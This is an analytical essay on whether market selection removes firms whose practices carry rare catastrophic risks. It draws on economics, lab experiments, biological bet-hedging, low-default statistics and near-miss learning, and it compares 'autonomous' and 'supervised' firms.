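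These results don't really contradict Dutta and Radner's, because without random losses, a reserve has no value as insurance and no firm goes bankrupt through bad luck. Blume and Easley conjecture that under uncertainty, selection would favor firms with a higher expected logarithm of revenue, which would fit the earlier results on long-run growth rates. Uncertainty is central to tail risk, so Dutta and Radner's model seems more relevant, even though it also leaves out sudden losses.

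### Selection among investors

Once firms can raise outside money, their survival depends on their investors. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund an inefficient firm, so selection has no inefficient firms to remove. If some investors forecast badly, the outcome depends on whether they lose their money to those who forecast better.

Under certain conditions, if some investors have correct beliefs, only investors whose beliefs are correct, or become correct through learning, keep any wealth in the long run. Their attitudes toward risk do not affect who survives. Blume and Easley describe this result, which Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 for one type of economy and which they later extended. It requires complete markets, meaning that investors can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. Investors must also be equally patient, and the economy's total resources must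 stay within fixed bounds.

When the odds are the same every year, a simple index determines the outcome:

survival index = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/q).

Here β is the investor's discount factor, which measures patience, *p* is the true probability of each event, and *q* is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero if the investor's probabilities are correct and positive otherwise. Investors whose index is below the highest lose their share of wealth.

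Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility trade claims on whether a severe failure will happen this year. The true probability is 2%. One investor knows this, and the other believes it is 0.5%. The optimist's wealth relative to the other's rises by about 1.5% in every year without a failure and falls by 75% in a year with one. In the long run, it shrinks by an average of about 1.3% a year. But the optimist's relative wealth grows in 49 years out of 50, and a discount factor about 1.3% higher would offset the mistake.

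Real investors can rarely trade claims on an accident at a particular company, and when markets are incomplete in this way, the result can reverse. If optimists drive the price of an asset high enough, investors with accurate beliefs may reasonably spend more now and save less. Their wealth then shrinks while the optimists' wealth grows. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2002 paper, one investor keeps investing in an inferior technology, while the other forecasts the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. The second investor takes over the market only if they start with more than 99.9% of the wealth.

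Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, leave learning from other people out of their models because they expect wealth to change hands faster than ideas spread in large financial markets. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade. Business practices are probably closer to the housing case, since a competitor can copy a method long before anyone goes bankrupt.

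### Experiments

Dutta and Radner's argument requires some entrepreneurs who are willing to give up profit for survival. *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014) tested whether people behave this way by turning the model into a laboratory game. Each subject managed a cash account that started at 40 points and moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, slightly more often up than down. At the start of each of 40 periods, the subject set a maximum balance, and the computer paid out anything above it. If the account reached zero, it stayed there until the period ended. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash left in the account was lost, so subjects earned money only from the payouts.

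In one version, the account usually survived under the most profitable policy, and subjects moved decisively toward that policy. In the other, the most profitable maximum balance was 7 points, which gave the account only a 15% chance of surviving the period. Subjects in this version kept far too much cash in the account, even with practice.

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain why subjects held so much cash. The *Supplement to "Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment"* (Oprea, 2014) shows that typical subjects could have raised their expected earnings and made them less variable by holding less cash. An extremely risk-averse subject would have withdrawn everything immediately. Oprea concludes that people have a bias toward survival itself, perhaps because they confuse keeping the account alive with earning money.

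The bias persisted when subjects received more feedback. Twenty-three subjects each managed four independent accounts under a single policy for 50 periods. The best maximum balance was about 11 points, but the median choice near the end was still 23. Among eleven subjects with only one account, the median was 24.5. Oprea found similar hoarding among 159 people across five versions of the game in sessions that let them change the maximum whenever they liked.

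These experiments make Dutta and Radner's survivors more believable, but they do not test market selection, because nobody was removed from the game for performing badly. The subjects could also see the odds on the screen and watch accounts fail repeatedly. Managers who have never seen a failure may be much less inclined to hoard.

Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, did replace people who performed badly, in an experiment involving 336 students. Four players at a time each received 100 points per round and chose how many to invest in a contest for another 100 points, which they shared in proportion to their investments. After each round, there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the players. In half of the 24 sessions, this was the player with the lowest payoff in the latest round. In the others, the computer chose the player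 at random.

Players who all maximize their own payoffs should each invest 18.75 points. To survive, however, a player only has to do better than someone else, and investing more also reduces the shares of the others. The best investment for survival is 25 points. If the other three invest *x* on average, a player who invests 25 finishes ahead of their average payoff by

3(25 − x)² / (25 + 3x),

which is never negative. The investment is therefore safe whatever the others do, although if everyone chooses it, each player earns 100 points a round instead of 106.25.

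After the first three replacement cycles, investments averaged 25.0 points when the worst performer had to leave and 27.7 when replacement was random. Investments also varied much less under selection, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 19 under random replacement. Over the whole experiment, payoffs averaged 99.9 points a round with selection and 96.6 without it. Selection moved people toward the best strategy for survival, which happened to make them richer because players without selection invested even more wastefully.

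Duffy and colleagues then asked whether selection had changed people's behavior or only who remained. They used players' first decisions in the selection sessions to estimate how likely a person was to last. When they applied the same estimates to the random sessions, the distribution of players' chances was almost identical, so newcomers arrived with much the same habits in both. Most of the difference between the sessions came from keeping the players who already chose well, although the survivors also moved closer to 25 points over time.

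Selection worked quickly here because a bad decision usually lowered the next payoff. It would work differently on a tail risk. Suppose one supervised firm competes with three autonomous firms that fail independently, and the market replaces the worst performer every year. There is a 94% chance that no autonomous firm fails in the first year, in which case the market replaces the supervised firm because its 4% growth is the lowest.

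## Does it matter whether failures hit one firm or all firms at once?

If every severe failure is fatal, the autonomous firm is certain to die eventually, but whether its practice survives depends on the combined capital of all the firms that use it. If failures strike firms separately, a practice can take over a market even though every firm that uses it eventually dies, but the practice can disappear in a single year if one event strikes them all.

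### A thousand firms of each kind

Suppose an industry starts with 1,000 autonomous firms and 1,000 supervised firms, all the same size, and every severe failure destroys the whole firm. With independent failures, about 20 autonomous firms fail in the first year and the other 980 grow by 10%. The growth factor for the whole group is

0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078,

so autonomous capital grows by 7.8% a year while supervised capital grows by 4%. After a century, only about 133 of the original autonomous firms remain, but they hold about 97% of the industry's capital.

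The practice loses market share only if its yearly hazard, *h*, is above about 5.5%, the point at which (1 − *h*) × 1.10 falls below 1.04. A firm with that hazard lasts about 18 years on average, so a practice can keep its market share even though nearly all the firms that use it fail within a human lifetime.

If failures are fully shared, a single event with the same 2% yearly probability destroys every autonomous firm. The practice grows by 10% a year until the event and then vanishes. Its chance of lasting *t* years is 0.98 to the power *t*, which falls to one half after about 34 years. If the event comes then, it will destroy most of the industry, because autonomous firms will already hold about 87% of the industry's capital.

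After a century, the practice's expected capital is about 1,828 times its starting amount in both cases. With independent failures, the actual total will probably be close to that. With shared failures, there is an 87% chance that no capital is left and a 13% chance that it has grown to almost 13,800 times the starting amount.

The result for independent failures has a condition that is easy to miss: the survivors have to turn into more firms. If they only get bigger, the last of the 1,000 will still die, typically after about 360 years, and an industry of ten autonomous firms will typically lose its last one after about 134. Suppose instead that a firm splits in two whenever its capital has doubled, which takes about seven years. Each firm then has about a 14% chance of failing before it splits. If *q* is the probability that a practice starting with one firm eventually dies out, then

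q = 0.14 + 0.86 × q²,

because the practice dies out if the first firm fails, or if it splits and both halves eventually die out. The solution is about 16%. For a practice that starts with ten firms, the probability is about one in a hundred million. Spin-offs and employees who leave to found competitors do this kind of splitting in real industries. Mergers do the opposite, since they put more of the practice's capital at the mercy of one failure.

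The calculation also uses the same hazard for every autonomous firm. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) shows that risks that persist from parent to offspring lead to even faster growth than independent risks. If half the autonomous firms had a hazard of 1% and the other half 3%, the average would be 2% at first, but the safer firms would gradually make up more of the group, and its growth rate would rise from 7.8% toward 8.9%. Selection would then remove the more careless version of the practice and help the practice itself spread.

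### Failures that are partly shared

Most dangers probably fall between the two extremes. Hotels on the same coast can be hit by the same hurricane, but a kitchen fire in one doesn't usually spread to the others. Similarly, firms that rely on the same AI model may share some of its faults.

The biologist Steven Frank gives a formula for the intermediate cases, where failures are partly correlated, in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment* (2011). The variance of a large group's average success equals the variance of one individual's success multiplied by the correlation between individuals. If the correlation between firms is 0.1, a thousand firms spread their risk no better than ten independent firms would.

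However, variance is a poor guide to rare large losses, as the shortcut for Kelly's rule showed. If a fatal failure hits all firms at once, the approximation Frank uses gives the autonomous practice a growth rate of about 6.7% a year, even though the practice will eventually fall to zero.

For catastrophes, the safer measure is the share of the practice's total capital that one event can destroy. This share plays the same role for the practice as severity does for a single firm. Suppose a shared event with a 2% yearly probability kills some of the autonomous firms while the rest grow by 10% as usual. Autonomy still outgrows supervision in the long run unless the event kills firms holding about 94% of the practice's capital.

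### Bet-hedging

Biologists have studied this problem for decades, because a drought or a hard winter can kill every organism that behaves in a certain way. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a "bet-hedger" as a type that has lower average fitness than its rival but wins because its fitness varies less.

Bacteria offer a clear example. When an antibiotic hits a population of genetically identical bacteria, a few cells usually survive because they were dormant. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, model this with growing cells that double in ordinary periods and die when the antibiotic comes, and dormant cells that survive either way but never divide. If the antibiotic comes with probability *p* in each period, and a fraction *u* of the cells is dormant, the long-run growth rate is

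p × ln u + (1 − p) × ln(2 − u).

A bacterial population's long-run growth rate is highest when the fraction of dormant cells, *u*, is twice the chance of antibiotics, *p*, as long as *p* is below one half. With a 2% chance of antibiotics, 4% of the cells should be dormant. A population with no dormant cells grows faster until the first dose, which kills all of it. Lacoste and colleagues point out that some cells are already dormant before any antibiotic arrives, so dormancy can't be only a reaction to the drug.

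This kind of hedging helps only against dangers that individuals share. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) credits the basic result to Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, who showed in 1969 that a population facing independent risks grows at the ordinary average of its possible growth factors. When the risk is shared, the population grows at their geometric mean, which corresponds to the long-run growth rate used for a single firm. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), by the economist Arthur Robson, found that selection in a changing environment favors types that are less averse to individual risks than to risks correlated across everyone.

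In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. That is a guess, and there are other explanations, such as news coverage.

An investor who owned the whole industry could hedge as the bacteria do. If fatal failures hit all autonomous firms at once and the investor rebalances yearly, the best division is about 63% of capital in autonomous firms and 37% in supervised ones. This gives a long-run growth rate of 0.054, compared with 0.039 for supervised firms alone. Competing firms have no common owner to do this. Bacteria don't need one because their dormant and growing cells carry the same genes, so the survivors rebuild the whole mixture, including the tendency to go dormant. Supervised firms that survive a catastrophe rebuild only supervised firms, and nobody pays them beforehand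 for being the industry's reserve.

A mixture could still arise from differences between people. In the model of *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, a population reaches the best possible growth rate when its members differ in how much they dislike shared risk. Business owners differ in this way too, but there is no particular reason to expect them to do so in the proportions that produce the best growth rate.

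In the two-firm example, 63% is also a threshold for growth. The autonomous practice's market share is expected to rise the next year if it is below 63% and to fall if it is above. Frank explains that fluctuations harm a rare type less than a common one, because a rare type's good and bad years barely affect the average it competes against. A practice that a shared failure will certainly destroy can therefore invade a careful industry quite easily. Its share can also pass 63%, because it rises in every year without a failure.

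### Brennan and Lo's model of behavior

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) uses the difference between shared and independent risk to explain where habits of choice come from. In its model, each individual lives for one period, chooses action *a* or action *b*, has offspring and dies. An individual chooses *a* with some probability *f*, without needing to think or learn, and its offspring inherit the same *f*.

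In their main example, conditions favor *a* 60% of the time, when it produces three offspring and *b* produces none. The other 40% of the time, the results are reversed. Always choosing *a* gives an individual the most offspring on average. But everyone faces the same conditions, so the first bad period wipes out all the individuals who always choose *a*. There is a 92% chance that this happens within five generations. A type that chooses *a* with probability *f* has a growth rate of

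ln 3 + 0.6 × ln f + 0.4 × ln(1 − f),

which is highest at *f* = 0.6. The winning type matches its choices to the odds. Experimenters have seen this "probability matching" in people, pigeons, fish and ants, and it had long puzzled economists, because someone guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would do better to say heads every time.

If each individual faces separate conditions instead, about 60% of a large population succeeds in every generation, and the type that always chooses *a* grows fastest. Its population grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, compared with 1.53 for the best type under shared risk. After 50 generations, it is about 3,325 times as large as the shared-risk population, even though each individual faces the same odds in both cases.

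The same reasoning explains why the model predicts aversion only to shared risks. Suppose a safe action gives 3 offspring and a gamble gives either a low or a high number with equal probability. If the risk is independent, one individual's bad luck offsets another's good luck in the same generation, so a gamble between 2 and 4 is exactly as good as a sure 3. If the risk is shared, a bad result leaves the whole type with fewer members to reproduce in the next generation. By Brennan and Lo's formula, selection favors choosing the gamble half the time only if it gives 2 or 4.5. Brennan and Lo call the extra 0.25 in the average an evolutionary risk premium. The premium rises steeply as the bad result approaches zero. If the bad result is only 0.1 offspring, the good result has to be about 90.

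These predictions apply to habits that selection has shaped over very many generations. No industry has kept the same habits through dozens of shared catastrophes, and managers, unlike the individuals in the model, can change their minds. So there is little reason to think that today's managers have evolved a suitable fear of the dangers that firms in their industry share.

Limited evidence suggests that the distinction matters for organizations as well as organisms. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of rules in online communities, found that a model based on each rule's average performance did not always capture what happened when conditions changed. One reason it gives is that selection on a rule also depends on whether the rule led to a community's failure at a vulnerable time.

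Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, extend the model to AI systems that spend some of their resources helping people. In return, people restore those systems after a failure that hits every copy at once. In the simplest version, the share of helpful behavior that selection supports is at most

p / c,

where *p* is the probability of a shared failure and *c* is the fraction of ordinary resources that helping uses up. The hedge is therefore small when failures are rare compared with its cost. The same formula gives the 37% for supervised firms, since supervision gives up about 5.5% of the growth factor in an ordinary year and the failure probability is 2%. If supervision gave up 20%, the best share would be only 10%.

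Lo and Zhao also show that mixing has no benefit if all members of a type act together. A company therefore hedges by supervising a third of its business every year, but not by supervising all of it one year in three.

### The adaptive markets hypothesis

Lo has built a broader theory of financial markets on these ideas. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) tried to reconcile the efficient markets hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect all available information, with the evidence that investors make systematic mistakes. Lo argues that investors are only partly rational. They follow rules of thumb, drop the ones that lose money, and compete with others doing the same, while the conditions they have adapted to keep changing.

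The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices are right in every period, whereas in Lo's hypothesis the degree of efficiency rises and falls with market conditions and the mix of investors. In the Nautilus interview *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (2017), Lo said that efficiency is a special case that arises when conditions are stable and selection has had a long time to work. He compared an efficient market to the great white shark, which is superbly adapted to its waters but would do much worse if their temperature changed.

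A long record of success in calm periods may not show whether a strategy can survive other conditions. *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012) describes the years from the mid-1930s to the mid-2000s as unusually stable for American stocks. A diversified portfolio earned similar returns, with similar volatility, over almost any stretch of ten or twenty years. Buying and holding index funds, or keeping 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, became standard advice because it worked well in those conditions. In the last quarter of 2008, volatility reached its highest level since the record began in 1926. The standard advice had been tested for seventy years, but only in stable conditions. Holding an index fund is a mild case, because a bad year doesn't ruin the investor. The problem would be much worse for a strategy that a change in conditions could destroy.

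Critics usually complain that the adaptive markets hypothesis predicts very little. In *What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (Advisor Perspectives, 2017), a review of Lo's book, Laurence Siegel applies Karl Popper's test that a hypothesis must be open to refutation. He thinks the efficient markets hypothesis passes, since a single lasting profit opportunity would refute it, and many have. Lo's principles seem to him to describe life truly, but in a way that no particular observation could contradict. The main prediction Siegel can find is that markets price some things, such as Treasury bonds, more efficiently than others, such as ancient Greek vases.

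Lo conceded the "qualitative nature" of the hypothesis from the start but argued that it had concrete uses in managing portfolios. A later example is that the reward for taking risk can turn negative for a time. Still, Siegel's criticism seems mostly right, because the hypothesis can explain any strategy's survival as adaptation and any failure as a change in conditions. It would need to specify in advance which changes will hurt which strategies. Brennan and Lo's model avoids this objection because it predicts which behavior will win, given the odds and the correlation.

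### When strategies change each other's returns

So far, the autonomous firms have grown by 10% in ordinary years no matter how many of them there are, but that is unlikely to last. If they compete by passing their savings on to customers, their growth will fall as the practice spreads. If fatal failures hit firms independently, the practice stops spreading once the autonomous firms' growth in ordinary years drops to about 6.1%, and the two kinds of firm can then coexist.

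Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated this kind of dependence in a market with one stock and one bond. Value investors buy when the stock looks cheap compared with its dividends, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders trade largely at random. Each group reinvests its profits, so its wealth behaves like the population of a species.

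No strategy is best in general. Value investors and trend followers each earn less as their own group gets richer, which traders call crowding. At one division of wealth, all three groups earn the same return, about 2% a year. Near that point, value investors gain when trend followers get richer. When value investors hold more than half the wealth, they lose.

On average, the simulated market drifts toward the division of wealth at which the groups earn equal returns, but after 200 simulated years, their wealth often differed from that division by more than 20%. The market was most turbulent when value investors had just lost heavily and trend followers were rich. Scholl and colleagues also varied how strongly outside investors respond to good returns. When they multiplied each return by five to represent these flows, nearly every run ended with one of the funds insolvent.

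Crowding can also turn separate risks into a shared one, because firms that hold the same assets all lose when some of them have to sell. In the "quant crash" of August 2007, which Siegel mentions in his review, a trading method called statistical arbitrage temporarily stopped working after large banks and hedge funds had adopted it. Returns from the years when few firms used the method would have been a poor guide to this risk.

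Scholl and colleagues then added an investor who follows Kelly's rule. This investor was very likely to survive for long periods but could still go bankrupt, because it estimates the odds from past prices and dividends. During a long rise in prices, the estimates climb, and under the rule the investor borrows more and more to buy stock. If prices then drop faster than the estimates adjust, the investor is still heavily in debt and loses everything.

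## How long does a rare danger stay hidden?

A bettor who estimates the odds from past results can go bankrupt when those results are misleading. Managers judging a practice with a rare danger face the same problem, usually with much less data. Even after the danger becomes obvious, capital takes time to move away from the firms that accept it. Recognizing the danger and moving capital are separate delays, so firms may keep growing after investors know their practice is dangerous, or go bankrupt before anyone has enough data to estimate the hazard.

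### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose *n* firm-years pass without a severe failure, where a firm-year is one firm operating for one year. If failures are independent and the hazard is always *h*, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

If a hazard would make this probability less than 5%, it is hard to reconcile with the record. To find the borderline hazard, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

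n × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small hazards, ln(1 − *h*) is close to −*h*, so after *n* firm-years with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence only that the hazard *h* is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a 2% hazard therefore takes about 150 firm-years without a failure.

| Yearly hazard | Clean firm-years needed to rule it out | Chance of no failure in 30 years at one firm |
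|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 21% |
| 2% | 149 | 55% |
| 1% | 299 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 97% |

At a 2% hazard, someone who spends a whole career at one firm will more likely than not retire without seeing a failure. A manager whose pay depends on a few good years is even less likely to see one in that time.

Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but also recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. A firm can likewise have no recorded failures because it didn't look for them.

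The 95% describes how surprising the record would be at a given hazard. It is not the probability that the practice is safe, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who starts out thinking that a practice is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to have a 2% hazard should still give the dangerous possibility a 27% chance after fifty clean firm-years. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, considers treating every possible hazard as equally likely at the outset, which avoids arguments between banks and their supervisors about which confidence level to use. With independent failures, the estimated hazard after *n* clean firm-years is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1.9% after fifty.

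More data of the same kind can't solve the problem completely. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an unseen outcome to within a given percentage of its true value. The rule of three is consistent with this because it gives only an upper limit. Someone with a record that rules out hazards above 1% still can't tell from it whether the hazard is 0.5% or one in a million.

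A clean record also gives no information about how severe a failure would be, although severity determines whether the autonomous firm eventually outgrows the supervised one. The first failure provides only one observation of severity and still leaves the hazard very uncertain. One failure in fifty firm-years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any annual hazard from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

### When firm-years count for less

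Banks have a similar problem with their safest borrowers, who may go years without a default. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) gives an example in which none of 300 borrowers defaults in a year. If defaults are independent, the 95% upper limit on the yearly probability of default is 0.99%, very close to the 1% given by the rule of three.

Pluto and Tasche then let the general state of the economy affect all the borrowers, with a correlation of 12% between changes in the value of their assets. The upper limit rises to 2.78%, because one good year for the economy could have kept them all from defaulting. About 106 independent borrowers would provide as much evidence as these 300. Five years without a default among the same borrowers lowers the limit to 0.37%, assuming the state of the economy in one year is only weakly related to its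 state in the next.

If failures always hit every firm at once, each calendar year counts as only one observation, however many firms there are. Suppose a thousand firms all use a practice for ten years without a failure. The upper limit on the yearly chance of failure is then 26%, compared with 0.03% if the record is wrongly treated as 10,000 independent firm-years.

The rule of three also requires the hazard to stay the same throughout the record. If fifty chemical plants run for ten years on new valves without an explosion, they provide 500 firm-years of data, enough for an upper limit of 0.6% a year. But this limit applies only to plants with valves less than ten years old, and the valves may begin to corrode in the eleventh year. A change in the surroundings can also raise the danger, for instance if a town grows up around a plant whose accidents used to harm nobody outside it.

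Frequent improvements to a practice make rare dangers harder to detect. If a hundred firms replace a technology every two years, they collect at most 200 firm-years on each version. If none fails and failures are independent, the upper limit on the annual hazard is about 1.5%. If a flaw would strike every firm in the same year, two clean years rule out only annual hazards above 78%. Older versions still provide some evidence about the new one, depending on how similar they are, but the rule doesn't measure similarity, so engineers have to judge it.

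Records can also look clean because failed firms are missing from them. If every severe failure puts a firm out of business, a survey of firms still operating will show no severe failures, however high the hazard is.

### Learning from near misses

The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that commercial aviation has become so safe that accidents no longer provide many lessons, and that "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) say organizations can make up for a shortage of events by studying each one in much greater detail or by simulating experience they haven't had. Near misses help with simulation because they let people work out what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

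Near misses can reveal a rare danger much sooner. Suppose a practice produces fifty near misses for every severe failure. A firm with a 2% annual hazard then averages one near miss a year, so it has about a 95% chance of at least one within three years. The ratio is hard to know, however, because unless engineers can calculate it, someone has to observe enough severe failures to estimate it.

American aviation has a national system for collecting such reports. Pilots report voluntarily and confidentially, and in return they receive limited immunity from penalties (Tamuz, 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*). Pooling reports from the whole country lets analysts find patterns that a single airline might dismiss as isolated events. However, a rise in reports doesn't reliably mean that flying has become more dangerous, because people choose whether to report.

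The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. This information did not reach the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration who could act on it, and the agency took no corrective action until after several accidents.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger afterwards and make riskier decisions. A Georgetown University news story describes a landing accident in which the pilots used a steep, fast approach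 known as a "slam dunk". The approach had worked before, although the runway was short for a Boeing 737.

Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, thinks research shows unequivocally that people find near misses reassuring much more often than alarming. He stresses that people can see the same near miss as proof of good precautions or of dumb luck, depending on what they hear about it. Hospital staff who break infection-control rules without consequences may conclude that the rules are forgiving before a more dangerous disease such as Ebola arrives.

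It is sometimes reasonable to feel reassured by a near miss, because it provides evidence both about how often dangerous situations arise and about how often they end badly. If a refinery's managers believed that pressure never approached the safety limit, an alarm should raise their estimate of the hazard. If they already knew that it reached the limit every month, another month without an explosion is mild evidence that the plant can withstand that pressure. The managers would be wrong to count only the good outcome. Some practices may produce no near misses, for example if one hidden defect either causes a disaster or does nothing.

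### How slowly markets punish mistakes

Market selection would not remove a dangerous practice immediately even if the danger were perfectly known, because it works by shifting wealth. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are permanently wrong about the economy's average growth rate alongside others who are right. If all the investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive in the limit. But when Yan calibrated the model, selection was "excessively slow".

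A simpler calculation shows why it can take so long. Suppose two investors divide their money between cash and a stock by Kelly's rule, and one of them misjudges the stock's expected return by *e*. If σ is the standard deviation of the stock's yearly returns, the mistake reduces that investor's long-run growth rate by

e² / (2σ²).

With σ at 20% and an error of one percentage point, the loss is 0.00125 a year. At that rate, the mistaken investor's wealth typically takes about 550 years to halve relative to the other's, and the mistaken investor still has a 40% chance of being ahead after a century. The loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of four percentage points makes it sixteen times as large, and relative wealth then typically halves in about 35 years.

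In Yan's model, a slight difference in preferences can outweigh such small losses and let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market, because survival depends on a combination of accuracy, patience and risk aversion. In the simpler example, an investor with a one-point error who spends 2.8% of their wealth each year will eventually overtake an accurate investor who spends 3%. Risk aversion also matters because, with standard utility functions, it affects how much people save when they expect to be richer later.

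Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found that mistaken investors lose wealth much faster when they can make mistakes about many assets. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. Small losses add up across assets. If an investor repeated the one-point error above in a hundred unrelated stocks, their log relative wealth would fall by 0.125 a year, which amounts to a 95% loss in about 24 years. By the same reasoning, markets should remove a firm that misjudges a hundred separate risks much sooner than one that misjudges only a single rare catastrophe.

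Selection may also stop before it has removed all the mistaken traders. In the model of *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), types of trading behavior gain or lose market share according to their relative performance. Under some conditions, any market that starts with both rational and less rational traders settles at the same mixture of the two. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2003) also showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth is negligible.

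### People who die before they are proved right

Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, give a different reason for selection to fail. They simulated a million people who traded every week for 300 years. The people bet on a public signal, such as whether an influential journalist would write an optimistic article, and the true probability of an optimistic signal was the average of everyone's beliefs. Life expectancy was about 50 years, and a newcomer with a random belief and no financial assets replaced each person who died.

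Market prices give more weight to the beliefs of the rich, so the probability they imply can differ from the true one. The gap was often below 1%, but at times it exceeded 15%. People whose bold bets happened to succeed became very rich and gained more influence over prices. Compared with a person who had neither debts nor financial assets, someone at the 99th percentile had about nine times the wealth, and someone in the middle had 39% as much.

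Bouchaud and Farmer agree that if the market price were correct, anyone who held on to a wrong belief would lose everything in the long run. But people with more accurate beliefs die before they can benefit, and newcomers keep replacing them. The richest people at any moment are those whose bold bets succeeded.

People in the model also have a reason to forget. Conditions keep changing, so those who rely mostly on recent results forecast better than those who weight their whole experience equally. In the main simulation, people have a memory of about one year, which suits a weekly signal but would be very bad for learning about catastrophes. Under the same rule, a disaster five years ago would have about half a percent of the weight of last week's result.

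The model contains no rare disasters, and it describes investors rather than firms. Death is probably less of an obstacle for firms, because a company can outlive its founder and keep both its capital and its safety rules. But the people who remember why a rule exists retire, and their successors may see only its cost.

### When selection is fast

Selection can work quickly if failures are frequent. At a 20% annual hazard, half of the firms using a practice have a failure within about three years, so owners and their competitors soon learn how dangerous it is. At 2%, it takes about 34 years for half of them to have a failure, and the careful firms may have gone out of business by then.

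Heavy borrowing also speeds up selection, because it makes small losses fatal, and small losses are usually more common than large ones. A firm with no debt can survive the same losses and might not change its methods.

Lenders can act fastest. A bank that borrows overnight has to renew its funding every day, so its lenders can close it within a day of bad news, whereas investors holding its ten-year bonds have to wait or sell them. Lenders who act on a suspicion can close a firm before its first failure, although they will sometimes be wrong and close a careful one. More often, they see the same clean record as everyone else and keep lending.

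## Can a risky firm drive out careful rivals before it fails?

A careful firm gains from a risky rival's failure only if it is still in business when the rival fails, which may be decades away. A small model shows how likely the careful firm is to last that long.

### The race between displacement and ruin

Suppose the supervised and autonomous firms start at the same size, and the supervised firm leaves the market once its rival is *R* times as large. In each year without a failure, the logarithm of their size ratio rises by ln 1.10 − ln 1.04, or about 0.056. The autonomous firm therefore needs

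T = ln R / (ln 1.10 − ln 1.04)

years to displace its rival. If *h* is the yearly hazard, the chance that it gets there without a failure is

P = (1 − h)ᵀ.

With *R* at 10, the autonomous firm takes about 41 years to displace its careful rivals and has about a 44% chance of doing so before its first failure. If it instead grows by 30% in ordinary years, it needs only about 10 years, and the chance rises to about 81%.

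| Autonomous firm's ordinary growth | Years to reach ten times its rival's size | Chance at a 2% hazard | Chance at a 5% hazard | Chance at a 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 44% | 12% | 1% |
| 15% | 23 | 63% | 31% | 9% |
| 20% | 16 | 72% | 44% | 18% |
| 30% | 10 | 81% | 59% | 34% |

For small hazards, a risky firm's chance of driving out careful rivals before it fails depends mostly on the ratio of the hazard to the gap in log growth. Doubling both leaves that chance almost unchanged, so a firm can adopt a much more dangerous practice and still drive out its rivals if the practice is also much more profitable.

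These odds assume that the first failure ends the race, which is the worst case for the autonomous firm. A failure that destroys half its capital only delays it by about 14 years. If failures destroy less than 93% of its capital, the autonomous firm has the higher long-run growth rate and will eventually reach any multiple of its rival's size. The race matters most above 93%, where the supervised firm has the higher long-run growth rate but may be driven out first. Even if every failure is fatal, the autonomous firm has a 44% chance of driving out a rival that never has a bad year.

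Starting size also matters. A newcomer that begins at a tenth of the supervised firm's size has to increase its relative size by a factor of 100. At 10% growth this takes about 82 years, and the newcomer has only a 19% chance of surviving that long.

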